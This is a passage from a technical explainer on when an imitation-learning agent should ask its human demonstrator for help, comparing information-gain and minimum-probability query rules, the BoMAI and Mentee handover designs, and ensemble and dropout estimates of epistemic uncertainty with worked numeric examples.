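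$$I = \sum_a \bar p(a)\sum_\pi w(\pi\mid a)\log_2\frac{w(\pi\mid a)}{w(\pi)}$$

The inner sum is the KL divergence of the new weights from the old ones, which measures how far the answer shifts the posterior. *I* is the average shift over the possible answers.

In the vegetarian question with equal weight on 1/3 and 2/3, a "yes" changes the weights from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3, a shift of 0.08 bits. A "no" causes an equal shift the other way, so the expected shift is also 0.08 bits, the same figure that comes from subtracting the entropies. If every remaining candidate gives the demonstrator the same probabilities, all the factors equal 1 and no answer can move the weights, so the gain is zero even if she is tossing a fair coin.

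### From choosing questions to deciding whether to ask

In 1956, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the value of an experiment by the information it is expected to provide. Machine learning researchers later applied the idea to *active learning*, in which a system chooses which examples a human should label. A simpler method from 1992, *query by committee*, draws several models that fit the data so far, has each vote on the answer to every possible question, and asks the question with the most evenly split vote. But a vote ignores how confident each model is. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, they split the vote evenly, although the answer would provide only about 0.0003 bits of information about which model is right.

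Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, named the information criterion BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, and gave a faster way to compute it. Computing the shift of the posterior directly requires updating the model for every possible answer to every possible question, and measuring the entropy of a distribution over all the model's parameters, of which there may be infinitely many. They instead computed the gain as the entropy of the forecast minus the average entropy of the candidates' predictions, which needs only the probabilities of the answers. The gain is large when the forecast is uncertain but the individual candidates are confident.

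"Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning" compared BALD with eight other methods. One artificial dataset had a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Query by committee and a method that chose questions by entropy alone both did poorly on it, because neither separates noise from ignorance. On many of the real datasets the entropy method did as well as BALD, which suggests that those data contained little noise. An entropy rule can therefore do well in tests on low-noise data and still fail with a human who chooses at random.

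*Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) uses BALD to decide what to ask a human expert, who will get tired or impatient after too many questions. BALD ranks a set of possible questions, but an imitator usually has only one to consider, about its current situation. It has to decide whether the answer would teach it enough to be worth the demonstrator's time.

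BALD also assumes that the system learns from each answer before choosing the next question. *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that retraining a neural network after every answer takes too long, so users of BALD commonly pick several questions at once and add up their scores. The sum can count the same information more than once. Two tosses of the trick coin score one bit each, but together they reveal only one bit. An imitator that retrained only at night would have the same problem and could ask about the trick coin repeatedly during the day.

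### Agents that hand over to a mentor

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, used the expected gain to decide when an agent should let a human take over. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a theoretical design that would need an impossible amount of computation. It seeks reward instead of imitating anyone. It works in a sealed room with a human operator, cares only about the reward in the current episode, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. Before each episode it either makes its own plan, using its most probable model of the world, or hands the whole episode to a human mentor, who has the role of the demonstrator. The probability of handing over is

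$$p = \min\{1,\; \eta \times \mathrm{IG}\}$$

where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain from an episode with the mentor, and η is a constant that the designer picks.

BoMAI has one set of weights for models of the world and another for the mentor's possible policies. It treats the two as independent, so its expected information gain (IG) is the sum of the gains expected about each. It may therefore hand control to the mentor even when it has no uncertainty left about her policy, because her actions can still reveal how the world responds. An imitator that only has to match her probabilities does not need that information about the world.

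Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove that the handovers become rare. The mentor takes an episode with probability *p*, so BoMAI's expected gain from that episode, before it knows who will act, is at least *p* × IG. Since *p* is at most η × IG, this is at least *p*²/η. Over its whole life, BoMAI cannot expect to gain more information than the entropy of its prior, which the design keeps finite. This limits the sum of *p*²:

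$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\eta\, H(\text{prior})}{w^*}$$

Here *w*\* is the joint prior weight of the true world and the true mentor policy. It appears because the limit on information holds on average over the prior, and the truth may be less favourable than the average. As with the minimum rule, the proof assumes realizability. Because the sum of squares is finite, the expected number of handovers in *T* episodes grows at most as fast as √*T*, compared with *T*^(2/3) under the bound for the minimum rule.

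In the travel agency, the entropy of the prior is log₂ 531,441, or about 19 bits. If an imitator there used this rule with η = 1, the same argument limits it to about 480 queries in 12,300 requests, averaged over all the demonstrators on its list. (The minimum rule's 487 came from a simulation with a very cautious α, so the similarity is a coincidence.)

An agent that works without episodes also has to decide how far ahead to look. Watching the mentor for one step may teach it nothing, while watching her walk ten steps to the end of a corridor teaches it what is there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, designed an agent called Mentee that considers stretches of every length. They first prove, under a mild assumption, that any agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable environment will end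 up either destroyed or unable to reach the states that would destroy it. Mentee therefore leaves exploration to a mentor, and defers to her at step *t* with probability

$$\beta_t = \sum_{m\ge1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Big\}$$

where *V*ₘ,ₖ is the information that Mentee expected, *k* steps ago, to gain from *m* consecutive steps with the mentor. Including these past values keeps the probability high for long enough to complete a stretch of *m* steps. The coefficients add up to one. Half of the total goes to single steps, a sixth to pairs, and less than 1% to stretches of ten, so a lesson that takes many steps to learn raises β only a little.

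Mentee's probability of deferring also goes to zero, and its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. But the proof is weaker for long stretches, because Mentee learns everything a stretch of *m* steps can teach only if the mentor acts at all of them. For single steps, the proof bounds the sum of the squares of the terms, as for BoMAI, but for stretches of ten it bounds only the sum of their eleventh powers, so those terms may fall very slowly.

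The authors tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. For each cell, Mentee considered fifteen possible mentor policies, one for each non-empty set of directions from which the mentor might choose with equal probability. Over 20 runs, it deferred on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 points, and earned more reward than the mentor and three agents that explored on their own. So it could learn from a random mentor without consulting her constantly. The authors caution that only its exploration is safe, because it may still generalise badly and walk into a trap when acting alone.

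### The two rules on the same three policies

Policies A, B and C from the minimum rule's example show the effect of the weights. For the actions L, R and S, policy A gives probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), B gives (0.6, 0.4, 0) and C gives (0, 0.1, 0.9).

Without C, the weights of A and B become 0.606 and 0.394, and the forecast probabilities are 0.539 for L and 0.461 for R. The entropy of this forecast is 0.99552 bits. A's entropy is 1 bit and B's is 0.97095, so their weighted average is 0.98856. The mutual information is the forecast's entropy minus this average, about 0.007 bits.

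With C included at a weight of 0.01, the forecast is 0.534 for L, 0.457 for R and 0.009 for S, with an entropy of 1.0608 bits. C's own entropy is 0.469 bits, which brings the average down to 0.9834. The mutual information is now 0.0774 bits. The shifts in the weights give the same total:

| Answer | Probability | Shift in the weights (bits) | Probability × shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.534 | 0.020 | 0.0109 |
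| R | 0.457 | 0.015 | 0.0067 |
| S | 0.009 | 6.644 | 0.0598 |

More than three quarters of the gain comes from an answer that the imitator expects less than 1% of the time.

Adding C multiplies the mutual information by eleven and the minimum rule's query probability by nine, from 0.1 to 0.9. At this weight, setting η to 12 makes the two rules agree almost exactly. They no longer agree when C's weight changes and A and B share the rest in the same proportion as before. In the table, α is 10⁻⁷, which keeps C in the top set whenever it is on the list.

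| Weight of C | Mutual information (bits) | Query probability, gain rule with η = 12 | Query probability, minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 0.0070 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| One in a million | 0.0070 | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0774 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.9 |

The imitator can't learn more about C from an answer than it has left to learn. When C has a weight of 0.01, the entropy of the question "is C right?" is 0.081 bits, and a single answer supplies 0.071 of them. At a weight of one in a million, the entropy is about 0.00002 bits. An answer would still be very good at settling whether C is right, but the imitator would gain little from it because it is already almost sure that C is wrong. Raising η doesn't help. At η = 130, the imitator would ask on about 90% of steps, but the small difference between A and B would cause this whether or not C was on the list.

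Suppose C is the true policy, so the demonstrator never picks L, but the imitator gives C a weight of one in a million. If the imitator uses η = 12 and draws from its forecast whenever it doesn't ask, it will make about eleven choices before its first query, and about six of them will be L. The minimum rule prevents this as long as C is in the top set. The proofs for Mentee have the same weakness more generally. They bound the squared error of its predictions by the expected gain divided by the lowest weight the truth ever has. If that weight is 0.01, a gain of 0.077 bits gives a bound of 7.7, which is uninformative because a squared error between probabilities cannot exceed 1. An agent doesn't know the weight of the truth, so it can't tell from a small gain how wrong its predictions may be.

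The gain rule saves more of the demonstrator's time. If B gave L a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.6, the minimum rule's query probability for A and B would fall by a factor of ten, to 0.01, but the mutual information would fall by a factor of about a hundred. Telling two policies apart also takes about a hundred times as many answers when the difference between them shrinks by a factor of ten, so the gain rule avoids asking about distinctions that are slow to learn and barely matter. It also asks less as the evidence builds up. When B's weight has dropped to 0.06, the mutual information between A and B is 0.0016 bits, while the minimum rule with α = 0.05 still asks on one step in ten.

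A designer who wants to learn quickly from few answers, and who can correct mistakes afterwards, should therefore prefer the gain rule. If a single L could be a disaster, the minimum rule is better, although it requires more questions and protects the imitator only if α is small enough to keep the true policy in the top set.

### Objections to the measure

Mutual information remains a popular measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls it "conceptually pleasing" because it equals the reduction in uncertainty that would come from knowing the model. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues argue that it is a poor measure of ignorance, showing that it lacks some of the properties they list for a good measure.

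One of these properties is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the learner knows nothing. For a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, and the other 0.72 bits of the forecast's entropy count as aleatoric. For the trick coin, the mutual information is a full bit, even though the learner already knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

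This ranking seems right for deciding whether to ask, because one toss reveals far more about the trick coin. Variance gives the same ranking, since the variance of the probability of heads is 1/4 for the trick coin and 1/12 for the other coin. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Houlsby and colleagues had a different purpose, to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

The ranking also depends on looking only one answer ahead. Seven tosses of the trick coin still reveal one bit, but seven tosses of the unknown coin reveal about 1.03 bits about its probability of heads, and further tosses reveal more. An imitator that judges its ignorance by the next answer alone will underestimate how much it has left to learn, which is a reason to consider longer stretches, as Mentee does. The total information from tossing the unknown coin has no limit, so the finite-entropy assumption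 behind the proofs for BoMAI fails. Even so, the gain from the *n*th answer falls roughly as 1/*n*, and if the imitator asked in proportion to that gain, its probability of asking would shrink as 1/√*t*.

Another proposed property is that the measure should not change when a belief keeps its spread but moves to a different average. Mutual information does change, from 0.039 bits when the probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.043 bits when the range is 0.45 to 0.85. (The paper prints 0.08 for the second range, apparently by mistake.) An imitator has good reason to want this change, because a given difference in probability is easier to detect, and matters more under the logarithmic loss, when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Wimmer and colleagues also claim that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same average.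 That looks like an error, since such a spread always lowers the average entropy of the candidates and leaves the forecast unchanged. Their example compares beliefs with different averages.

Their criticism of the aleatoric half is harder to answer. The average entropy of the candidates is only an estimate of the demonstrator's randomness, and it depends on what the learner doesn't yet know. In three of four image-recognition tests, this estimate started high and fell as the learner saw more data, although the randomness in the data had not changed. An imitator that treats the average entropy as the human's actual randomness will therefore overestimate it while it still knows little about her.

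Researchers have proposed several alternatives. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) measures uncertainty separately for each possible outcome. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also works outcome by outcome, using an approximation to mutual information. For each outcome, it divides the variance of the candidates' probabilities by twice their average, and it adds the results. This sum always rises with disagreement. But like mutual information, it is not greatest under complete ignorance, and it changes when a belief shifts even if its spread stays the same.

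With A, B and C, the approximation gives about 0.66 bits, nearly all of it from S, while the mutual information is 0.077 bits. The approximation still gives about 0.66 bits if C's weight is one in a million, because the variance and the average for S shrink together. A query rule based on the approximation would therefore respond to an unlikely candidate much as the minimum rule does, as long as the calculation included that candidate.

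Young raises a different problem: information about the policy may not help predict the choices that matter. The value of an answer for predicting a particular future choice is the information it gives about the policy, minus the information it would still give to someone who already knew that choice. If the travel agent's taste in breakfast places has nothing to do with her taste in dinner places, a question about breakfast may reveal a full bit about her policy, but the subtraction leaves no value for predicting dinner. An answer can even increase the uncertainty that comes from ignorance. Suppose a hidden bit of her policy and tomorrow's choice are independent coin flips, and an observation reveals only whether they match. Before the observation, knowing the hidden bit would not help predict tomorrow's choice. Afterwards it would determine that choice, so the uncertainty about tomorrow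 now comes from ignorance rather than chance. Houlsby and colleagues had already offered a partial remedy, a version of BALD that counts only information about the parameters the designer cares about.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply to the whole debate that nobody needs to argue for a measure from a list of desirable properties, because the measure follows from the choice of loss. They have the model draw outcomes from its own beliefs and score them against the true distribution. With the logarithmic loss, the expected score splits into three parts:

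$$\text{expected loss} = \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p) + I + \sum_\pi w(\pi)H(\pi)$$

where *p* is the true distribution. The last two terms are the usual epistemic and aleatoric measures. Other losses produce other measures from the literature, which fits the argument of Bickford Smith and colleagues that the right measure depends on which mistakes are costly.

The remaining term is the gap between the forecast and the truth, which the imitator cannot compute from its own candidates. When A is the only candidate left, the mutual information is zero whatever the demonstrator does. But the gap is about 0.13 bits if she chooses L with probability 0.3, and infinite if she never chooses L.

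## Estimating disagreement with ensembles of neural networks

Both rules need a list of candidate policies and a posterior weight for each. Neither the list nor the weights can practically be computed when the imitator is a neural network. The network's policy depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and every setting of them is a different candidate. Large language models have billions of parameters, but even if a network had only a thousand and each could take only two values, Bayes' rule would require a sum over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

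Designers instead train a few networks that all fit the demonstrator's answers, and compare their predictions. Where her answers determine what she would do, the networks should give similar probabilities. Elsewhere they may disagree, and designers use that disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

### Training and comparing the members

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed this use of ensembles. Each member outputs a full set of probabilities and trains on a *proper scoring rule*, such as the logarithmic loss. The expected value of such a loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones.

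The designer of an imitator collects the demonstrator's choices and the situations in which she made them, then trains *M* networks separately on these data. Each network starts from different random parameters and usually sees the data in a different order. In a new situation, the imitator runs every network and averages their probabilities into a forecast. The disagreement is the mutual information from the gain rule with a weight of 1/*M* on each network, so it equals the entropy of the forecast minus the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes it as the information that the outcome carries about which network produced the prediction.

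Suppose a travel agency's imitator is an ensemble of five neural networks, and it needs the answer to the vegetarian question for two clients. It has seen the demonstrator answer for the first client hundreds of times, and she says "yes" about two nights in three. The second client is new and unlike anyone in the data.

| | Familiar client | New client |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities of "yes" | 0.65, 0.68, 0.66, 0.70, 0.64 | 0.97, 0.05, 0.90, 0.45, 0.96 |
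| Average forecast of "yes" | 0.666 | 0.666 |
| Entropy of the forecast (bits) | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| Average entropy within members (bits) | 0.917 | 0.437 |
| Disagreement (bits) | 0.002 | 0.482 |
| Query probability under the minimum rule | 0.06 | 0.92 |

The forecasts are identical, so a rule based on their entropy would treat the clients alike, but the disagreement is more than two hundred times larger for the new client. The last row is calculated with the five members as the top set. For the familiar client, the lowest probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 0.64 and 0.30, which leaves a probability of 0.06 for asking.

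Five networks are a poor replacement for a cautious top set, though. Policy C in the earlier examples had a posterior weight of only 0.01 but strongly affected the minimum rule. Even if training produced networks in proportion to their posterior weights, which is not guaranteed, an ensemble of five would include C only about 5% of the time.

Small ensembles also underestimate disagreement, because the average used to measure each member's deviation includes that member. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying the estimate by *M*/(*M* − 1), where *M* is the number of members. This doubles the estimate for two members and raises it by a quarter for five. The correction is approximate and works best when the members' predictions are close together.

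### Continuous actions

A robot or a car chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. If each member predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², the *law of total variance* splits the variance of the combined forecast:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{average of the variances}} + \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_i (\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}$$

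*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same split to a robot's movements, calling the average of the variances aleatoric and the variance of the means epistemic.

On a familiar bend, five networks might predict that the driver turns the wheel by an average of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, each with a variance of 36. The means have a variance of 0.4, so the total variance is 36.4. On a strange road, they might predict averages of 4, 4, 10, 16 and 16 degrees, each with a variance of 7.6. The total is again 36.4, but now 28.8 of it comes from differences between the means. If a designer drew one action from each network and took the variance of the draws, the result would estimate the total variance, which includes the driver's randomness.

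The variance of the networks' means can miss disagreement about the shape of the distribution. Suppose one network predicts that the driver will go straight, and another predicts that she will swerve 20 degrees left or right with equal probability. Both means are zero, so their variance is also zero, even though the two predictions have no action in common.

### EnsembleDAgger

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses disagreement to decide when to hand control to an expert, the paper's term for the demonstrator. It builds on DAgger, an algorithm that lets a half-trained imitator act some of the time, records what the expert would have done in the resulting situations, and retrains the imitator on all the data so far. The imitator learns to recover from situations that the expert would never get into by herself. But it may crash during training, because a basic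 version of DAgger decides who acts with a weighted coin toss.

EnsembleDAgger replaces the coin toss with two conditions. The variance among the networks' actions, which Menda and colleagues call *doubt*, must be at most χ. The squared distance between the networks' average action and the expert's action, the *discrepancy*, must be at most τ. If both conditions hold, the imitator takes the average action; otherwise, the expert acts.

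The full rule saves the expert no work, because she acts whenever doubt is high and must still supply an action for comparison when it is low. Menda and colleagues wanted to keep the system safe while it learned and weren't trying to minimise queries during an episode. An imitator that has to decide whether to ask can use only the doubt condition, which requires no input from her in advance.

They argue that doubt can serve as a measure of danger because experts avoid dangerous states, so states missing from an expert's data are more likely to be dangerous. They acknowledge that this fails where the expert often has to pass close to danger to reach her goal.

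In their first experiment, Menda and colleagues trained ten networks to balance a simulated pendulum. They set the thresholds so that each condition, used alone, let the imitator act in the same share of states. The doubt condition confined it to states near those in the data, while the discrepancy condition let it act in scattered, often dangerous regions where its output happened to match the expert's. With thresholds fixed in advance, the doubt condition led to no failures in 30 repetitions of six training rounds, while both versions of the discrepancy condition led to some.

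The other experiment used five small networks on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For the same loss of performance during training, the doubt condition produced a better imitator than the discrepancy condition. Using both conditions always improved performance during training, but produced a slightly better imitator than doubt alone in only one of the settings tested.

Neither experiment is a strong test of how the method handles a random human. The pendulum expert was deterministic. The HalfCheetah expert was random, but the networks learned only one best action for each state, because such networks are easier to train. The variance among them still leaves out most of the expert's randomness, as a query rule requires. However, Menda and colleagues assume that the expert has one main way of acting. If she passed an obstacle on the left and on the right equally often, networks that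 minimise squared error would all learn to steer between the two, straight at the obstacle, and the variance among them would be low.

A low-disagreement rule can also waste the expert's time. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports that in a driving simulator, an uncertainty rule with a fixed threshold kept triggering requests to the expert at the same places after the imitator had become competent there. Networks can disagree slightly about how to take a bend even when any of their answers would be acceptable.

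### Dropout, and a system that asks a language model

*Dropout* is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. If the designer leaves it on after training and runs the network many times on the same situation, the outputs vary. The imitator can treat them as the outputs of different ensemble members, so the designer needs only one training run.

Menda and colleagues compared dropout with ensembles by training networks on eight points from a wavy curve. The benchmark was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose exact posterior is easy to compute. By eye, the ensembles' uncertainty resembled the benchmark more closely than dropout's did, and the simplest ensemble needed an eighth as many passes through the data as dropout. But the points contained no noise, so the comparison provides little evidence about separating noise from ignorance.

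Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, use dropout to decide when a trained agent should seek help. The agent doesn't imitate anyone, and the helper is a language model instead of a human. The task is FrozenLake, a grid where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal without falling into a hole. At each step the system runs the agent's network 100 times with a fifth of its units switched off, then computes the average entropy of the outputs and the disagreement among them. If the sum of the two exceeds a threshold, the language model receives the agent's proposed move and either keeps or replaces it.

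That sum is the entropy of the average forecast. So although *When to ASK* measures ignorance and randomness separately, its trigger is an entropy rule that does not distinguish between them. Monteiro and colleagues argue that a language model can also help by breaking the tie when several routes are equally good. This is reasonable for an agent that needs one good action, but not for an imitator that has to match the probabilities of a human who chooses randomly.

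The policy alone earned average rewards of 0.93, 0.86 and 0.79 on new six-by-six, seven-by-seven and eight-by-eight maps, the sizes it had trained on. None of the seven language models clearly improved on this, and one with 3 billion parameters lowered the reward on eight-by-eight maps to 0.71. Policies trained on eight-by-eight maps earned almost nothing alone on smaller maps. Adding a language model of 32 or 72 billion parameters raised their reward to 0.95 on four-by-four maps and to between 0.58 and 0.68 on seven-by-seven maps.

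These gains don't show that the trigger picked the right moments to ask, because the system consulted the language model at every step of every transfer run. A rule that always asked would have given the same results. Monteiro and colleagues add that language models fail when they work alone, but the scores they cite for this come from maps of the original sizes, so it is unclear how much the agent's suggestions contributed on the smaller maps.

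### How an ensemble can agree and be wrong

The members of an ensemble share their training data, their input variables and usually their architecture, so they also share any mistakes these cause. If the travel agent alternates between vegetarian and other restaurants, five networks that don't receive the previous night's choice will all predict a 50% chance of a vegetarian restaurant, with almost no disagreement.

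Networks can also agree because they all make the same sensible hedge. Young tested this in a version of the hidden-bit problem where training data come only from the first situation, and the outcome in the second matches the bit nine times in ten. The true epistemic uncertainty about the second situation is 0.53 bits. An ideal ensemble would contain some members that predict 10% and others that predict 90%. But the best single prediction for a network that can't know the bit is 50%, and training pushes every member towards it. The measured disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, which left almost no signal for a rule that uses disagreement to decide when to ask the human.

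The proof behind this experiment applies to networks that learn the best possible prediction across many possible worlds, as when a developer trains a model on simulated examples of every kind of demonstrator. An ensemble trained once on one fixed set of answers is closer to the opposite case, where many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly. Young solves this case for linear models with more parameters than data points. Training doesn't change combinations of parameters that the data don't constrain, so these keep their random starting values, which makes the ensemble's members disagree.

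If the starting values have a standard deviation of α and the correct Bayesian prior has a standard deviation of τ, the ensemble's variance at a new input is (α/τ)² times the true posterior variance. (This α and τ are different from the α of the top set and the τ of EnsembleDAgger.) Doubling α therefore quadruples the apparent ignorance, even though the networks have learned from the same answers. Ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

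The factor is the same for every input, so in this linear case the ensemble ranks situations correctly by uncertainty even if every figure is far too large or small. A designer might trust the ranking and set the threshold by trial, but shouldn't treat the disagreement as an accurate measurement in bits. With real networks, the ranking may also be wrong.

### Disagreement in larger models

Bigger networks tend to disagree less. Kirsch showed one way this can happen by training 24 image classifiers and averaging their predictions in groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, the disagreement between them fell sharply, because averages over many networks differ little. The disagreement also became slightly less useful for distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

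Kirsch suggests that a wide network may itself behave like an ensemble, averaging over its many units. In tests with handwritten digits, the networks in an ensemble of ten disagreed less when they were wider, at about the same accuracy. This held for both digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing. By masking different parts of a single wide network, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks that disagreed nearly as much as the members of a normal ensemble. This result fits the explanation, but the paper acknowledges that it isn't proof.

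The wider digit classifiers disagreed less, but they were slightly better at telling unfamiliar images of clothing from digits. That ability depends on whether clothing gets higher disagreement scores than digits, not on how large the scores are. However, a fixed query threshold that suited a narrow network could trigger too few queries in a wide one.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found a similar collapse at ordinary model sizes in graph neural networks, which process data about linked objects. The ensemble members had different parameters but computed nearly the same function.

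For language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of a model's error an ensemble can detect. Let *E* be the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, given how unpredictable the text is. An average member's loss above that floor then has two parts:

$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ensemble}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ensemble}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

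Combining the members removes the visible part of their error, which reflects their disagreement. The invisible part is the error that remains, including errors that all the members share.

In public families of language models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the visible part by about 24% to 37%. The fitted trends for the invisible part imply a larger fall of about 42% to 53%. Disagreement therefore shrinks as models grow, but it seems to make up a growing share of the models' ignorance. How fast that share grows is uncertain because nobody knows *E* exactly, and under some estimates the share grows only slowly.

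The same experiments offer some support for using disagreement instead of entropy. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ranked passages by how far each model's predictions were from those of a larger reference model. For the larger public models, disagreement predicted this ranking better than entropy did. But the reference model is only a stand-in for the truth, and predicting web text is a different task from predicting one person's choices.

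### Cheaper ensembles

Few designers can afford to train several large language models from scratch, so a common substitute is to keep one model fixed and train several *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that modify its behaviour. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses five adapters that differ only in their random seeds. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) also uses five, but varies their size, their learning rate and the parts of the model they modify, and trains each on a different random resample of the data. The experiment didn't include an ensemble that varied only the seeds or the data, so it doesn't show whether the extra variation helped.

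*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes how much the adapters disagree on each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Most tokens in computer code are indentation, brackets and keywords, on which the adapters easily agree. An imitator that averaged disagreement over a whole program could therefore miss the one line where it didn't know what the programmer wanted.

Other methods keep even less variety. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate uncertainty in models that score a language model's answers, including a method that applies dropout only at the input to the final layer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that learns a distribution over a single adapter's parameters, and another that adds such a distribution to an existing adapter without retraining.

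Sharing a base model removes much of the disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately on the same remaining data in different orders. If they shared a fraction *s* of the training, the proportion of the disagreement they lost, compared with fully independent models, was approximately

$$0.857\, s^{0.445}$$

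Models that share the first half of training disagree about 63% less than independent models, and the formula predicts a reduction of about 82% for models that share the first nine tenths. LoRA adapters trained from a point five eighths of the way through disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as models that updated all their parameters from the same point. Together with the formula, this implies that the adapters kept only about 8% to 15% of the disagreement among independent models.

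Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty for agreement between members, but it didn't help. The members disagreed more, mostly because each had become less accurate. Disagreement in an ensemble of adapters may still show which of the demonstrator's habits the ensemble hasn't learned from her answers, but it will be much less sensitive to mistakes the base model made before it was trained on those answers.

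### Estimating ignorance from a single policy

*Vision–language–action policies*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are also costly to train more than once. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, avoid an ensemble by measuring how far the current situation is from the demonstrations. They take the policy's internal representation *z* of the situation and compare it with the representations of situations in the training data. With a single demonstrated situation *z*₁, their score reduces to

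$$u = 1 - \frac{k(z,z_1)^2}{1+\lambda}$$

where *k* is a similarity that falls from 1 for identical representations towards 0 for distant ones, and λ is a small constant. The score is close to 1 in an unfamiliar situation and close to 0 in one that the demonstrations cover.

On a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated robot, this score was about as good as the disagreement between two policies at predicting which tasks the robot would fail and at selecting useful new demonstrations. It was up to about 50 times faster to compute. Keller and colleagues also used it to hand the most uncertain situations to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human. They caution that the benchmark mainly tests whether a score recognises tasks with few demonstrations. It is a weaker test of how well a score ranks situations within a task, because chance variation in the robot's performance hides many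 of the differences.

The demonstrator's actions don't enter the calculation, so a random demonstrator can't raise the score. After *n* demonstrations of the same situation, the score is λ/(*n* + λ). With λ = 0.001, a value that Keller and colleagues use, one demonstration lowers it from 1 to about 0.001. A single "yes" from the travel agent would therefore count as nearly complete knowledge, even though an imitator needs many answers to tell a probability of 1/3 from 2/3. A larger λ would slow the fall.

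*INSIGHT* (2025) trains a small additional network to recognise patterns in one policy's output probabilities that precede failure. A single policy provides no measure of disagreement between models, so the additional network has to learn from labelled examples which kinds of uncertainty call for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a language model that can interpret images to judge the likely outcomes of a robot's possible actions. It calibrates those judgements with *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out examples to set a cut-off with a chosen error rate. Depending on the result, the robot acts, asks the user a question in ordinary language, or requests retraining because none of the actions it can produce would do the job.

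## How a random human gets mistaken for an unknown one

An ensemble can separate ignorance from randomness only if the designer compares its members' predicted probabilities. Many robot policies output only actions. If the designer compares those instead, a human whose choices vary can look like one the system doesn't know. The same mistake occurs when every candidate on the imitator's list is deterministic, because none of them can describe a random human.

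### Comparing draws instead of distributions

Suppose the demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1) equally often, and all five networks in an ensemble have correctly learned to give each side a probability of one half. The mutual information is then zero, so under the minimum rule the imitator would never ask the human. But the designer draws one action from each network and computes the unbiased sample variance of the five draws.

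| Split of the five draws | Probability | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 5/8 | 1.2 |
| Four to one | 5/16 | 0.8 |
| All the same | 1/16 | 0 |

The variance averages 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the imitator asks on 15 visits in 16. Her answers don't make it ask less often, because the networks have nothing left to learn. A single draw replaces a network's forecast with one action, as though the forecast had given that action a probability of 1, so five identical forecasts look like confident forecasts that conflict.

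*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to get past a circle to reach its goal. Some demonstrations go round it clockwise and others counterclockwise. The actions of separately trained policies agree along either path and differ far from both, as a query rule needs. But they also differ where the paths fork, even though the demonstrations cover that point well.

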